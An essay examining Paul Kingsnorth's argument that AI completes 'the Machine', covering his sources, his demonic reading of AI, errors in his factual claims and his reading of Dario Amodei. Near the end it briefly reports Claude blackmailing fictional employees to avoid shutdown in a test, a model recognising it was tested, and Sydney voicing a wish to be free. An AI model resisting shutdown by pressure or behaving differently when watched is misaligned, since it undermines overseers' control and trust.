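# Paul Kingsnorth on artificial intelligence as the culmination of the Machine

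## Who Kingsnorth is and what he means by the Machine

Paul Kingsnorth (born 1972) is an English novelist, essayist and former environmental campaigner who lives in the west of Ireland. "The Machine" is his name for the technological and cultural system of modern life, and for the human urge to control that he thinks drives it. He argues that over several centuries people in the West have replaced God, nature and finally humanity with their own constructions, and that artificial intelligence completes this replacement.

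Kingsnorth's career has involved most of the causes that feed his argument. The account of it in *Occasionally Asked Questions*, on his website, begins with his time as deputy editor of The Ecologist, a British green magazine, in the late 1990s. In 2009 he and Dougald Hine launched the Dark Mountain Project with a manifesto in which they asked why nobody was writing as if ecological collapse were real. It was an artist's manifesto, as Front Porch Republic's *The Word and the Machine* (2025) notes, and was meant for serious writers. He then published three novels set across two thousand years: *The Wake* (2014), which was longlisted for the Booker Prize, *Beast* (2016) and *Alexandria* (2021). After *Savage Gods* (2019), a book about whether writing was worth doing, he stopped writing for a year. In January 2021, after passing through atheism, Zen Buddhism and Wicca, he joined the Romanian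 Orthodox Church with a baptism in the River Shannon, a conversion he recounts in *The Cross and the Machine*. That year he also began The Abbey of Misrule, a series of essays on the newsletter platform Substack, which he turned into *Against the Machine: On the Unmaking of Humanity*, published in September 2025.

### Three senses of one word

Kingsnorth defines the Machine many times but never settles on one definition. In the book he likens himself to Ahab circling the whale. He mainly uses the term in three senses.

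In one of Kingsnorth's senses, the Machine is a system of technologies and institutions. His fullest description is a pair of lists from a 2021 Substack essay, which The American Conservative reprinted in *Man Against The Machine*. The list of characteristics describes a large, centralised society with an effective bureaucracy and enough police and soldiers to keep order. Most of its people live in cities and depend on the system to survive, so they tend to defend it. The system needs new markets and keeps replacing human parts with technological ones. The list of values includes progress, openness, individualism, the belief that new technology is benevolent and inevitable, and the conviction that there is no alternative. In the book he shortens this to "an intersection of money power, state power and increasingly coercive and manipulative technologies".

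In the same passage, which Rhys Laverty quotes in Mere Orthodoxy's *After the Machine*, Kingsnorth also defines the Machine's essence in psychological terms, as "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance". He writes that cars and laptops are products of the Machine, not its essence.

Kingsnorth described a further sense of the Machine in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* (2025), an interview with Sayers, the editor of the British magazine UnHerd. He said modernity is "a way of seeing" that is very good at parts and bad at wholes.

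These senses of the Machine are connected, though Kingsnorth, who says he can neither read nor write theoretical books, prefers images to diagrams. In his account, people want control, and where they have the power, they build institutions that provide it. The next generation grows up inside those institutions and learns to see a forest or a workforce as a stock of interchangeable parts, which makes the next tool seem like common sense. Kingsnorth describes the end of this process as "the replacement of nature with technology" (quoted in Word on Fire's *Modernity and the Machine*, 2025), for the sake of total human control over a wholly human world.

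### Where the idea comes from

Kingsnorth acknowledges that none of this is original to him. William Cobbett, the English radical of the early nineteenth century, called something similar "the Thing". The word "Machine" and much of the theory come from Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology who published the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Mumford found the first machine society in Egypt under the pharaohs. Its components were labourers, "the machine made of human parts", and its product was the pyramid, which he compared to a space rocket because both use enormous amounts of labour to carry a favoured few into heaven. A Machine can therefore exist without engines, as long as it has central command and people who can serve as components. Kingsnorth also adopts Mumford's view that no society exerts itself on that scale for purely material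 ends, so if people sacrifice that much for an economy, the economy has become their god.

Kingsnorth takes the idea of "technique" from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. It is the drive to master things by reason, to turn qualities into quantities and to put chaos in order. Kingsnorth is most concerned with its momentum. Technique creates a network of tools, and the network pushes the rest of society to conform to it. His everyday example is a London café that saves paper by making customers scan a QR code to see the menu, so anyone who wants lunch there needs a phone.

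Kingsnorth draws on Simone Weil to describe what people lose. In *The Need for Roots*, written in exile in London in 1943, she defined a rooted person as one who takes an active part in a community that keeps alive both treasures of the past and expectations of the future. In an essay on Weil for UnHerd, Kingsnorth (2021) uses her remark that "whoever is uprooted himself uproots others" to explain how uprooting spreads. In his account, states and landowners in Europe first dispossessed their own populations, who then carried the process abroad.

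The "way of seeing" owes most to the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who argues that the brain's left hemisphere attends to parts and its right hemisphere to the whole, and that in the modern West the left has usurped the right. Kingsnorth may take this diagnosis further than McGilchrist would like. In "The Cassandra of 'The Machine'," a review of the book in *The New Atlantis*, Charles Carman quotes McGilchrist crediting the left hemisphere with "nothing less than civilisation itself" and declaring himself "passionately opposed" to anyone who would give up clarity and precision. Kingsnorth, by contrast, lists reason itself among the marks of the Machine's gaze. He suggests in one place that people should be reasonable rather than rational, but Carman found no satisfying account of the difference.

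### From Christendom to the screen

Sayers asked Kingsnorth where it all went wrong, suggesting Aquinas, the Reformation, the Enlightenment and the car, all candidates from the book. Kingsnorth replied that Sayers had left out the pyramids. The history still has a main sequence of stages, each of which removes something specific.

Kingsnorth's account of the Machine begins with the collapse of Christendom. His premise is that every culture rests on a sacred order, whether or not its members know it. He writes that "there is a throne at the heart of every culture", and that people take their instructions from whoever sits there. For some 1,500 years the biblical story provided that order in the West. The editors' introduction to his extract *How the West Lost Its Soul* credits the story with shaping the working week, the picture of the universe and the idea that individuals have God-given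 rights. On this account, the West lost God as the source of authority and of limits when Christendom collapsed. Kingsnorth told the interviewer in Van Maren's *The Last Dregs of Christendom* that Christendom turned into Enlightenment liberalism, which is now failing too because it had nothing under it except individualism.

*The Free Press touts faith again* (2025), a post on Why Evolution Is True, objects that the largely atheist societies of northern Europe do not seem short of meaning or purpose. It anticipates the reply that these societies live off a Christian inheritance. Kingsnorth says something close to this about the England of his childhood, which he remembers as "surviving on spiritual credit". He does not say when the credit should run out, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against him.

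In Kingsnorth's account, nature lost its standing with the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment. His history of the West opens with the Genesis story, in which creatures, humans and creator all live in communion. The later mechanistic view treated the living world as material to take apart and improve. Cocker (2026), in *Will we ever stop predicting the end of civilisation?*, summarises the charge that Western people adopted science as their chief test of truth, deposed the old gods and installed power, self and money. The French Revolution then turned the attack on religion and custom into a political programme. But Kingsnorth also faults Augustine and Aquinas for helping to separate humanity from nature and nature from the divine, which would place the start of the trouble earlier, inside Christendom.

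Cocker, a nature writer, complains that the book has hardly anything about the living world. *Against the Machine?* (2025), a review in Crisis Magazine, criticizes Kingsnorth for going on too long about waste and carbon. Both could be right, since the book discusses dumped electronics and greenhouse gases but has little on which creatures and habitats the Machine has replaced, or what it has replaced them with.

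Kingsnorth is far more concrete about enclosure and industry, the stage at which people lost their places and livelihoods. Enclosure turned common land into private property, and Kingsnorth holds that the industrial revolution required both this and the destruction of the peasantry and the artisans. Kingsnorth (2023) describes a weaver's house in early modern England. The family worked and traded there, raised and trained its children there, and grew food beside it. The factory system separated these activities, sending adults to a workplace, children to a school and everyone to the shops. He borrows the phrase "moral economy" for what the factories destroyed, a local system of work and exchange in which community ties came before price. In his view, the Luddites were defending it when they broke machines in the early nineteenth century. England had become mainly urban by 1850, and most of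 the world's people were living in cities by 2007.

Digital technology extends the process into the home and the mind. Kingsnorth imagines the cables, satellites and data centres as "the Grid", a web of shining lines closing around him. He writes that a family may still live where its ancestors did, but the smartphone it gives a child will unmoor that child "more effectively than any bulldozer". At this stage people lose unmediated experience, and then any settled sense of what a human being is, because bodies and minds start to look like more material for improvement. Artificial intelligence is the last step in this process.

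In *The Cross and the Machine*, Kingsnorth summarizes this sequence in theological terms. He writes that the rebellion against God became a rebellion against creation, including human nature, and that "we were building a machine to replace God".

### Four Ps, four Ss and one religion

Kingsnorth summarizes this history with two sets of initials, and jokes that doing so is itself rather machine-like. He says most cultures have been based on four Ps. *Paul Kingsnorth's "Against the Machine"* (Chalberg, 2026) gives the book's definitions: the past is where a culture comes from, people are who it is, place is where it is, and prayer is where it is going, in its relation to God or the gods.

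He sets four Ss against these. Science provides an account of origins without myth. The self becomes the highest good. Sex affirms individual identity. The screen is the main distraction from reality and the "interface" that directs people towards a post-human future. Some of the substitutions are exact. Science now explains origins, as the past used to, and the self replaces the people. Sex corresponds less closely to place.

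Kingsnorth calls the four Ss "less an ideology than a theology", and the creed that holds them together is Progress, by which he means the belief that moral and technical improvement is endless and that the future will be better than the past. When Edward Goldsmith, his employer at The Ecologist, announced a book called *Against Progress*, the young Kingsnorth was furious and thought it was like insulting somebody's religion in public. He now thinks that the comparison was accurate and that Goldsmith was right.

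Kingsnorth calls Progress a religion because it tells people where history is going and what is worth a sacrifice. He says people don't recognize it as a story: "We think it's the truth", he told Emergence Magazine in *The Myth of Progress*. He argues that socialists and capitalists disagree about how to reach the same goal, and that conservatives amount to "a hesitation within liberalism", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Roger Scruton. He also draws on the historian Eugene McCarraher to argue that the modern West never became disenchanted, but moved its worship to the economy and stopped calling it worship.

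This is persuasive as a description of how some people talk about growth and technology, but the argument depends on the premise about the throne, that every culture must have a sacred order even if its members deny it. If so, modern culture has one by definition, and Kingsnorth only has to name it. Someone who thinks a society can run on habit, law and competing loyalties has no reason to accept the premise. Kingsnorth also told Sayers that people in the West have stopped believing in Progress, which suggests that it has a weaker hold on them than his account of an invisible, universal faith implies.

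### Is the Machine just modernity?

The most common complaint about the concept is that it is too broad. The Crisis reviewer lists the things that the Machine either is or has helped to cause: AI, economic growth, climate change, imperialism, leftism, conservatism, open borders, nationalism and cars. He finds the term "almost indistinguishable from the word 'modernity' itself". In *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, a 2026 review for Philosophy Now, the philosopher Charles Repp treats "the Machine" and "modernity" as synonyms. He adds that Kingsnorth describes the Machine's origins as distinctly modern but then offers ancient Egypt as evidence. Carman, the harshest of the three, writes that some of the book's claims are "too vague to call either correct or incorrect", and that if a drive for ambition and control is the sign of the Machine, it is hard to think of anyone who is not part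 of it.

The argument about artificial intelligence depends heavily on what "the Machine" means. If it only means modernity, then calling AI its culmination just means that AI is the latest modern thing, which nobody disputes.

Kingsnorth had given his best answer before these reviews appeared. When Sayers asked whether he hated modernity, he said yes, but that he preferred to think of it as a way of seeing rather than a period of time. This answers Repp's point about Egypt, because a way of seeing can appear under the pharaohs, return in Rome and become dominant only in the modern West, much as people lent money at interest long before there were capitalist societies.

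This doesn't answer Carman's point, and arguably makes the problem worse, because a way of seeing that goes back to Eden and is also a tendency in every person has no boundaries, while a historical period at least has some. To set a boundary, Kingsnorth would need a rule for telling which tools and institutions fall outside the Machine. His account of the Luddites suggests one. Quoting the sociologist Craig Calhoun, he writes that they opposed new machinery in a way that was "thoughtful, not absolute", accepting machines that strengthened the moral economy and objecting to those that broke it. This test is usable, and a given device could pass or fail it.

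Kingsnorth applies this test unevenly. Repp notes that he attacks cars but praises his own Volkswagen van. Cocker notes that, in a chapter on how to warm a house, he counts wood fires as rooted but not heat pumps. In cases like these, he seems to be judging by taste. The test works better for artificial intelligence, whose makers say openly that they want it to do what people do. The Crisis reviewer, who had little patience with the concept as a whole, thought Kingsnorth was strongest in the chapter on artificial intelligence.

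## Why he thinks AI completes the project

Kingsnorth gives a historical and a supernatural reason for seeing artificial intelligence as the culmination of the Machine's long development, and he moves freely between them.

Kingsnorth's historical reason is that AI is "just the latest phase of the long Industrial Revolution", as he puts it in *Writers Against AI*, an essay of February 2026. In his account, machines took work from handloom weavers and farmers, and now they are taking it from the middle classes. He says he doesn't much care about the jobs but does care about stories, because he thinks people are storytelling animals if they are anything. He expects AI to write novels and essays that readers can't tell from human ones, and he asks what the point of humanity is if machines can do the research, build the houses and tell the stories.

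Readers can follow Kingsnorth's account of AI as the latest phase of the Machine without believing in spirits, but that account doesn't show that AI is the last phase. In the comments under another essay, a reply that is evidently his calls AI "just the latest manifestation of something much bigger", which leaves room for another phase after it. His case that AI completes the project rests on a further claim, that people were trying to make a god all along.

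### The argument of "The Universal"

Kingsnorth makes that case in "The Universal", which he published on his Substack on 13 April 2023. The Free Press ran a shorter version later that year, the day after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued there that AI would save the world, and the essay became a chapter of *Against the Machine*. *AI Demonic* (2023), an article for the Christian magazine Touchstone, opens with the same sentence as the essay, in which he calls the internet and its consequences a disaster for the human race. In the Free Press version he says he won't try to prove anything and will only ask what force lies behind the screens, but the essay still contains an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

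1. Every new tool extends something people can already do. Kingsnorth takes this from Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist. A club extends the fist and a wheel extends the legs.
2. Digital technology extends consciousness. McLuhan wrote in 1964 that electric media had stretched the human nervous system around the globe, and that the final phase would be "the technological simulation of consciousness".
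3. The new AI systems have abilities that nobody planned and nobody can explain. Kingsnorth's examples come from a talk in San Francisco by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology.
4. The builders fear what they are building, carry on regardless, and describe the work in religious terms. The journalist Ezra Klein reported that many of them felt a duty to usher in a new form of intelligence. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur and transhumanist (someone who wants to overcome human biological limits, including death), says "we are making God". Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google, answers the question whether God exists with "Not yet".
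5. Modern materialism has no words for such an arrival, but older cultures did. They all told of an unseen realm with its own beings, and Kingsnorth asks whether the new intelligence comes from there.
6. The network may therefore be a body whose mind is still forming. The internet is its nervous system, cobalt and silicon are its flesh, and people build its mind by pouring their own minds into it all day.

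The weakest step in Kingsnorth's argument is from machines that extend human consciousness to machines that house a new one. A telescope extends sight, but it doesn't see anything. McLuhan was writing about machines extending the human process of knowing to the whole of society. Kingsnorth needs the machines to be a body for something else, an idea he found in a much stranger writer.

### Ahriman

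Readers kept telling Kingsnorth to read Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian occultist who founded the spiritual movement anthroposophy. In a lecture in Zurich in 1919, Steiner described history as a spiritual evolution in which three beings act on humanity. Lucifer draws people away from matter into a vague oneness. Ahriman, named after a Zoroastrian demon, draws them into matter, calculation and technology. Christ holds the two in check. Steiner said that Christ had already appeared in the flesh and that Ahriman would do so around the start of the third millennium.

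David Black, a computer scientist who followed these ideas, wrote a paper in 1986 about how Ahriman might manage it. Black had noticed that hours at a computer made his thinking more exact but shallower and less tolerant of ambiguity. He proposed that electricity was the start of Ahriman's substance and that the computer was his working body, which would grow as computers connected to each other.

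Kingsnorth writes, "I don't buy Steiner's theology", and says that only the picture intrigues him. He drops the three beings and the timetable, but he keeps Black's idea of a worldwide machine body waiting for an occupant, which Black got by applying that theology. Kingsnorth then finds "the same story" in Black, McLuhan, the AI developers and the technology writer Kevin Kelly. But McLuhan describes a nervous system that belongs to humanity and Black describes a body that belongs to a demon, so the agreement is less impressive than it would be if all four were describing the same thing.

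Kingsnorth draws on René Guénon as well as Steiner for this figure, according to a book review by Ethos, an Australian Christian organisation. Guénon, a French convert to Sufism, described the modern West in 1945 as living under a "Reign of Quantity". That idea is closer to Kingsnorth's usual complaint about technique, and it works as a description of a culture whether or not any such figure rules it.

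### Genesis and the singularity

*The Neon God*, the sequel to "The Universal", puts the idea into a Christian form. Kingsnorth treats the internet as the result of eating from the tree of knowledge instead of the tree of life, and technological progress as "choosing information over communion". In Genesis the serpent promises Eve that she and Adam will be like gods, and Kingsnorth thinks the builders of AI have accepted the same offer. *The Machine, AI, and Transhumanism* (Muehlenberg, 2026), a sympathetic Christian account of the book, likewise treats the new technologies as an attempt to replace God or invent one, much as Marxism was.

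"The Neon God" begins on Mount Athos, the monastic republic in Greece, where Kingsnorth was appalled to see a monk take a smartphone out of his robes. He then describes machines already in places of worship: Mindar, a robot that recites sutras in a Kyoto temple; a statue-like device in Warsaw that answers questions with Bible verses; and BlessU-2, a German robot that offers blessings in several languages. He takes these as signs of uncritical surrender by clergy who have accepted what he calls the myth of neutral technology, the belief that a tool is good or bad only according to how people use it. BlessU-2 is a poor example of this, because the Protestant church that exhibited it in Wittenberg in 2017 wanted visitors to debate whether a machine can bless anyone.

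Kingsnorth traces the ambition to make gods further back in an essay on Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist. *Touchstone* reprinted the essay from Kingsnorth's Substack in its November/December 2026 issue, with the subtitle "On Refusing the Temptation to Make & Be Gods". Kingsnorth dates Vinge's 1993 paper to "three decades ago", so he probably wrote the essay in about 2023 or a little later, and it shouldn't count as his reaction to the AI of late 2026.

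Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, told a symposium sponsored by NASA that technology would soon create "entities with greater-than-human intelligence", a change he compared to the rise of human life. He listed four ways it could happen. Computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent, people might merge with their machines, biologists might improve the brain, or a large computer network and its users might "wake up" together. The last of these is almost exactly the picture in "The Universal", except that Vinge's version has no demon. Since then, progress has mostly come from companies training particular models in particular data centres, and nobody has shown that the internet as a whole is waking up.

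### How literally he means it

One section of "The Universal" is titled "What if it's not a metaphor?", and by the end Kingsnorth finds it obvious that something is on its way in. In a passage quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness*, he argues from his faith that anyone who believes in demons that try to separate people from God should expect them to work through technology, because that is the best way to get people's attention. He is slightly more guarded in the book, where he writes that AI, "on the right lips, can sound like just another way of saying 'Antichrist'."

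In an interview in autumn 2025, Sayers read Kingsnorth the passage about a body coming to life, and he replied, "I think that's true. I'll stand by that." He then said he didn't know what the mind was, and that it might be the Antichrist, a man, something demonic or something humans can create, though he doubted that humans could create a mind at all. He also allowed that AI might be a bubble and that everyone had made a fuss about nothing. In October the evangelical theologian Russell Moore, introducing a conversation with him, summed up his view less cautiously, calling the internet a giant Ouija board and AI an invocation, not an invention (*Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*, 2025). In November Kingsnorth asked Ross Douthat of The New York Times, "Are we creating these things or are we summoning them?" (quoted in Aaron Labaree, *What Moloch Wants*, Cleveland Review of Books).

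The question to Douthat explains how Kingsnorth can hold the other two opinions at once. If a mind is forming in the machines and humans can't make minds, it must have come from somewhere else. A sceptic can start from the same doubt and conclude that no mind is forming. Kingsnorth prefers the idea that one is being summoned because he already believes in external forces of evil, as he told Sayers, and has a strong sense that "something quite dark is happening". He means the summoning literally, in that he thinks a real spiritual power may be at work, but he hasn't committed to which one.

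### What the builders' words show

Much of the case depends on how technologists talk, and here Kingsnorth is careless. He makes much of the verb "usher", asking whom the developers are ushering in. But the word comes from Klein, who was summarising what many developers, though "not all", told him after some pushing. Klein wrote that they wanted to usher in a "new form of intelligence". Later in the essay Kingsnorth changes this to "a new consciousness", still in quotation marks, and by the time he spoke to Sayers it had become a "new being". By changing the wording he assumes what he is trying to show, because an intelligence can be a capacity for solving problems rather than a consciousness or a being.

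The other people Kingsnorth cites are also an odd selection. Rothblatt, Kelly and Kurzweil are well-known futurists, but none of them led the work on the chatbots that prompted the essay. Kurzweil's god is an enhanced humanity rather than a being that arrives from elsewhere. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a study published by the University of Southern California, quotes his prediction that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. This fits the Genesis reading, in which people want to become gods, much better than the idea that they are summoning one.

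The religious tone has ordinary explanations. One is that it is inherited from religion. Meghan O'Gieblyn, in an essay carried by the Oxford Martin School, recalls reading Kurzweil after Bible school and recognising the shape of the story, with its series of epochs and its promise to resurrect minds on supercomputers. Another is money. An article in The Spectator Australia argues that technology bosses can tell algorithms from magic, but that many choose not to because belief in the paranormal is profitable. Chess, in *A Demon in a Box?*, introduces the spiritual talk about AI with the story of Kevin Mannis, who listed a wine cabinet on eBay in 2003 with a warning that it held a malicious spirit, and later admitted he had made the story up.

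If influential technologists say they hope to build a god, that is decent evidence that they want to. Kingsnorth can reasonably take their ambition seriously, and it supports his view that AI continues an old wish to replace God. But their statements aren't evidence about what the machines are, because someone who sets out to make a god may instead make a very good program.

### The facts from Harris and Raskin

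The rest of Kingsnorth's support consists of factual claims, most of which he took second-hand from the talk in San Francisco. His three most striking claims vary widely in accuracy.

Kingsnorth writes that over half of those developing AI see at least a ten percent chance that it will lead to human extinction. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which contacted some 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and heard from 738. Only 162 of them answered the relevant question, which was about the chance that losing control of AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent. A more general question about AI causing the same outcomes produced a median of 5 percent. When AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the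 wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Kingsnorth presents the views of a small sample of researchers as those of the whole industry, but their worry was real and appeared again in the larger survey.

He also writes that by November 2022 ChatGPT had the "theory of mind" of a seven-year-old. Psychologists use the term for the ability to work out what other people believe or want. They often test it with stories about a character who holds a false belief, such as what is in a mislabelled bag. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave such stories to language models in early 2023 and reported that OpenAI's November 2022 model solved 93 percent of them, about as well as nine-year-olds, so Kingsnorth's number was if anything too low. Then Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made small changes to the stories. When a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"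 was transparent, the model still expected the character looking at it to believe the label. Kosinski's published version of 2024 counted a task as solved only if the model also got a set of control stories right. The November 2022 model's score fell to 20 percent, while GPT-4, released in 2023, reached 75 percent, the level of six-year-olds. Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people and found that it was at least as good at spotting false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at recognising a faux pas.

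The claim was premature in April 2023 but soon became largely true. It still doesn't help Kingsnorth's argument, which treats theory of mind as "a key indicator of consciousness itself". Most three-year-olds fail false-belief tests, and nobody doubts that they are conscious. Passing the tests shows that a program can predict what people will think, which is impressive but doesn't show that it is conscious.

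The third claim is that AIs trained in English started speaking Persian, "having secretly taught themselves". This is wrong as he tells it. The claim probably comes from a Persian question-answering test in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, on which small models did badly and the largest ones suddenly did much better. Those models had been trained on some Persian, because their training data included web pages in many languages. Terra Blevins and Luke Zettlemoyer showed in 2022 that even supposedly English collections contain enormous amounts of text in other languages, and that models do better in a language the more of it they were trained on. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported that many sudden jumps in performance come from all-or-nothing scoring and become gradual under a finer measure. A reader objected on Kingsnorth's comment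 page at the time that programmers knew exactly how an English program comes to speak Persian, which overstated their knowledge but was closer to the truth than the essay.

The essay's most vivid example has a similar problem. Kingsnorth quotes from a two-hour conversation in which Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Kingsnorth gets the impression of "some being struggling to be born". But Roose had invited Sydney to talk about its hidden "shadow self", then asked what it would do without any rules or filters. Chatbots are also trained on human writing, which includes many stories about machines that long to escape. Another commenter thought such outbursts only echoed the technicians, angry teenagers and shallow journalists who had supplied the text.

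Harris said in the talk that nuclear weapons don't make stronger nuclear weapons, but "AIs make stronger AIs", and that remark has aged well. Kingsnorth reports in *Writers Against AI* that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that its systems might be only a year or so from building their successors on their own. Kingsnorth adds that these systems won't be especially motivated to obey people, but the passage he quotes allows for anything from "completely pliant and obedient" to "strange and alien".

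Much of Kingsnorth's argument remains without the mistakes. McLuhan's theory of tools predates all of these findings and doesn't depend on them. The builders of AI are still afraid, some of them still talk about God, and they still learn what their models can do by testing them, because they don't program each ability by hand. But the Persian story and the Sydney transcript were Kingsnorth's best reasons for thinking that something other than training was at work. Without them, only his intuition supports the step from a powerful network to a body with a mind of its own.

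### Two replies to the supernatural claim

Kingsnorth doesn't dispute that. "It's a kind of a feeling, it's an intuition", he told Sayers. "I'm not trying to prove anything." He suggested waiting five years to see whether the bubble bursts or the world enters "very uncharted territory". Waiting would show how powerful AI becomes, but it wouldn't settle the spiritual question, since people could build something overwhelming without demonic involvement.

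Charles Carman, in The New Atlantis, accepts these terms and advises reading the book as episodes in a story rather than as an argument its author means to defend. He compares Kingsnorth to a woman in an Agatha Christie mystery who tells Hercule Poirot that someone is slowly poisoning her. Poirot finds her tale artificial, delays his journey by a day and arrives to find her dead. Although Carman complains about vagueness, he thinks that anyone who waits for certainty about a slow poisoning will wait too long. That is a fair reason to act on an unproven warning, but not to accept Kingsnorth's account of what is causing the harm.

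Labaree, in the Cleveland Review of Books, takes the theory more seriously and rejects it. He thinks most reviewers have politely ignored the book's religion, but that the book makes little sense without it, because only the devil could connect internet shopping, the enclosure of common land and the scientific method. He enjoys the devil as a character and says the story could have made a good novel. But he writes that a machine has a design, and he sees only "convenience and greed and sheer simian shortsightedness" here. He is horrified that nobody is behind the change.

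Kingsnorth has come closer to this view than Labaree allows. When he explained to Sayers why nobody could shut the system down with a pickaxe, he said it felt as if some being were rising, or perhaps only "our own slightly warped way of seeing" turned into a technology. If it is only a way of seeing, there is no Antichrist or other being to summon. But people would still be building a replacement for themselves, and his historical reason for calling AI the completion of the Machine's work would be just as strong.

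## Why he refuses AI instead of trying to make it safe

Many people who fear AI work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and values people intend it to have. Kingsnorth shows little interest in this. He discusses no alignment technique in *Writers Against AI*, the 12 February 2026 essay in which he launched a campaign of refusal, in the Free Press version of "The Universal", or in his interview with Sayers. He also doesn't argue in any of the three that researchers will fail to make AI safe. He has four other reasons for refusing it. He states them all outright, but he is usually talking about technology in general or the people who build AI, so applying them to AI safety requires inference.

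### His reasons

Kingsnorth's most general reason is that, as he put it in 2023, "Technology is not neutral. It never was." He thinks a tool changes the people who use it, whatever they use it for. According to the opposite view, the myth of neutral technology, all that matters about an AI model is how people use it, such as whether a chemist uses it to find a medicine or to make a poison. He begins *Writers Against AI* with a passage in which McLuhan compares the content of a medium to a piece of meat that a burglar carries to distract the watchdog. On this view, arguing over whether a chatbot's answers are accurate distracts people from how the chatbot changes them.

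His evidence is slight. One professor told him he makes students write by hand so they can't use AI, and another, who teaches English literature, said his students can no longer concentrate on a whole novel. The second problem may owe more to phones than to chatbots. But if the harm lies in handing over one's thinking, a safer AI could make it worse, because people would trust it with more. Kingsnorth doesn't draw that conclusion. He also says that the book is a technology, and perhaps the only one he ever fell in love with, so a tool that isn't neutral can still be good. This reason supports judging AI by what it does to its users, but it doesn't settle whether AI is good or bad.

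Kingsnorth also distrusts people who warn of an AI catastrophe but keep building AI. He had made this point about developers in general in "The Universal", and in 2026 he reminded his readers that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was warning them about the machines, was also building them. He implies that nobody should rely on such people for safety.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives an answer that Kingsnorth doesn't report. He writes that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He therefore wanted democracies to gain a lead and use it to build more carefully, and by November 2026 he was proposing ways to slow the work down. His argument is serious, but it is also convenient for the head of an AI company. He half admits this when he writes that trillions of dollars a year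 make it very hard for anyone to restrain AI.

Third, moderation fails if by using AI you are helping "to construct your own replacement". In 2023 this claim depended partly on his idea that a mind is forming in the network, but it can also be read literally, since companies train their models on what people write. Kingsnorth says of writers who welcome AI that "they are food, and so are all of their words". He is talking about moderate use, but the argument extends easily to safe design, because an AI that behaves well can still replace people.

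Anthropic pirated Kingsnorth's novel *Alexandria* and three of his other books, along with many thousands by other people, and he says it used *Alexandria* to train its systems. Writers and publishers sued, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which Kingsnorth describes as the largest copyright settlement in American history and as "peanuts" to a company then worth almost $350 billion. He counts it as a win for the little guy, but it was a limited one because the claims concerned the pirated copies. The judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, so the settlement doesn't let novelists keep lawfully bought copies of their books out of a model. Refusing to use AI withholds money and attention from the companies, but it doesn't stop them from training on a writer's books either.

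Kingsnorth's fourth reason is that AI's benefits, such as cures for diseases, would leave open his question about the point of humanity. He doesn't argue that AI will fail to produce those cures, but a safe and capable AI raises the question at least as sharply as a dangerous one.

He comes closest to saying so in his novel *Alexandria*, as he describes it in the essay. It is set a thousand years from now, when what appears to be a vast AI named Wayland is removing humanity from the Earth out of compassion. Wayland reasons that without bodies there would be no war, rape or ecological destruction, and that uploaded minds could live forever without suffering. Only a few people, including a small band in the flooded fens of eastern England, have refused to go. Most people in the story no longer valued life in a body enough to stay. An alignment researcher might call Wayland misaligned for wanting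 to abolish something people value, but making it more obedient would not have made them value that life more.

### His reading of Amodei

Kingsnorth recommends two of Amodei's essays to anyone who wants to know what is happening and who is driving it. The first, *Machines of Loving Grace*, dates from October 2024 and shares its title with the University of Southern California study. The second came out on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Kahn thought the second essay was worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings, but Kingsnorth uses only the warnings.

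Kingsnorth calls the first essay a paean that H. G. Wells could have written in about 1890, with pistons and steam in place of computers. He accurately quotes its hopes of ending most diseases, lifting billions of people out of poverty and reviving liberal democracy. But he says Amodei promises all this within the next five to ten years. Amodei counts those years from the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he thought could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Amodei also writes that he doesn't know whether the world he describes is realistic.

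Kingsnorth is less fair to the second essay. Amodei says he wants a "battle plan" to defeat the risks of AI, and Kingsnorth asks whether we are already at war with the machines. But machines that turn on people are only one of Amodei's five risks. The others are terrorists who use AI to kill, governments or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very rapid change. All four could happen even if AI were perfectly obedient.

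Kingsnorth says the new AIs won't be especially motivated to obey people. This overstates the passage he quotes and contradicts what Amodei concludes a few pages later. Amodei considers misalignment a real risk but rejects the idea that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He hoped during 2026 to train Anthropic's model, Claude, so that it would almost never go against the spirit of its constitution, a document of values and principles Anthropic uses to train it.

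That training is the first of four defences Kingsnorth omits. Amodei also wants researchers to look inside models and trace how they reach their answers, to find deception that ordinary tests miss. He wants companies to monitor models in use and publish what goes wrong, and he wants laws that require such openness, like those California and New York have passed. The same pages contain better support for Kingsnorth's fears than his paraphrase does. When Anthropic told Claude in an experiment that it would be shut down, Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible for the shutdown. A later model recognised that it was in a test, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to trust.

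His best criticism, which is half right, is that both essays "struggle to answer" what people are for. In 2024 Amodei admitted to "a lack of clear answers" about work and meaning, but he did offer one. He wrote that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't much mind, and that he enjoys swimming and video games although others are better at them. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. In 2026 he added that people can find purpose in "stories and projects that they love", and that society must stop tying self-worth to economic value.

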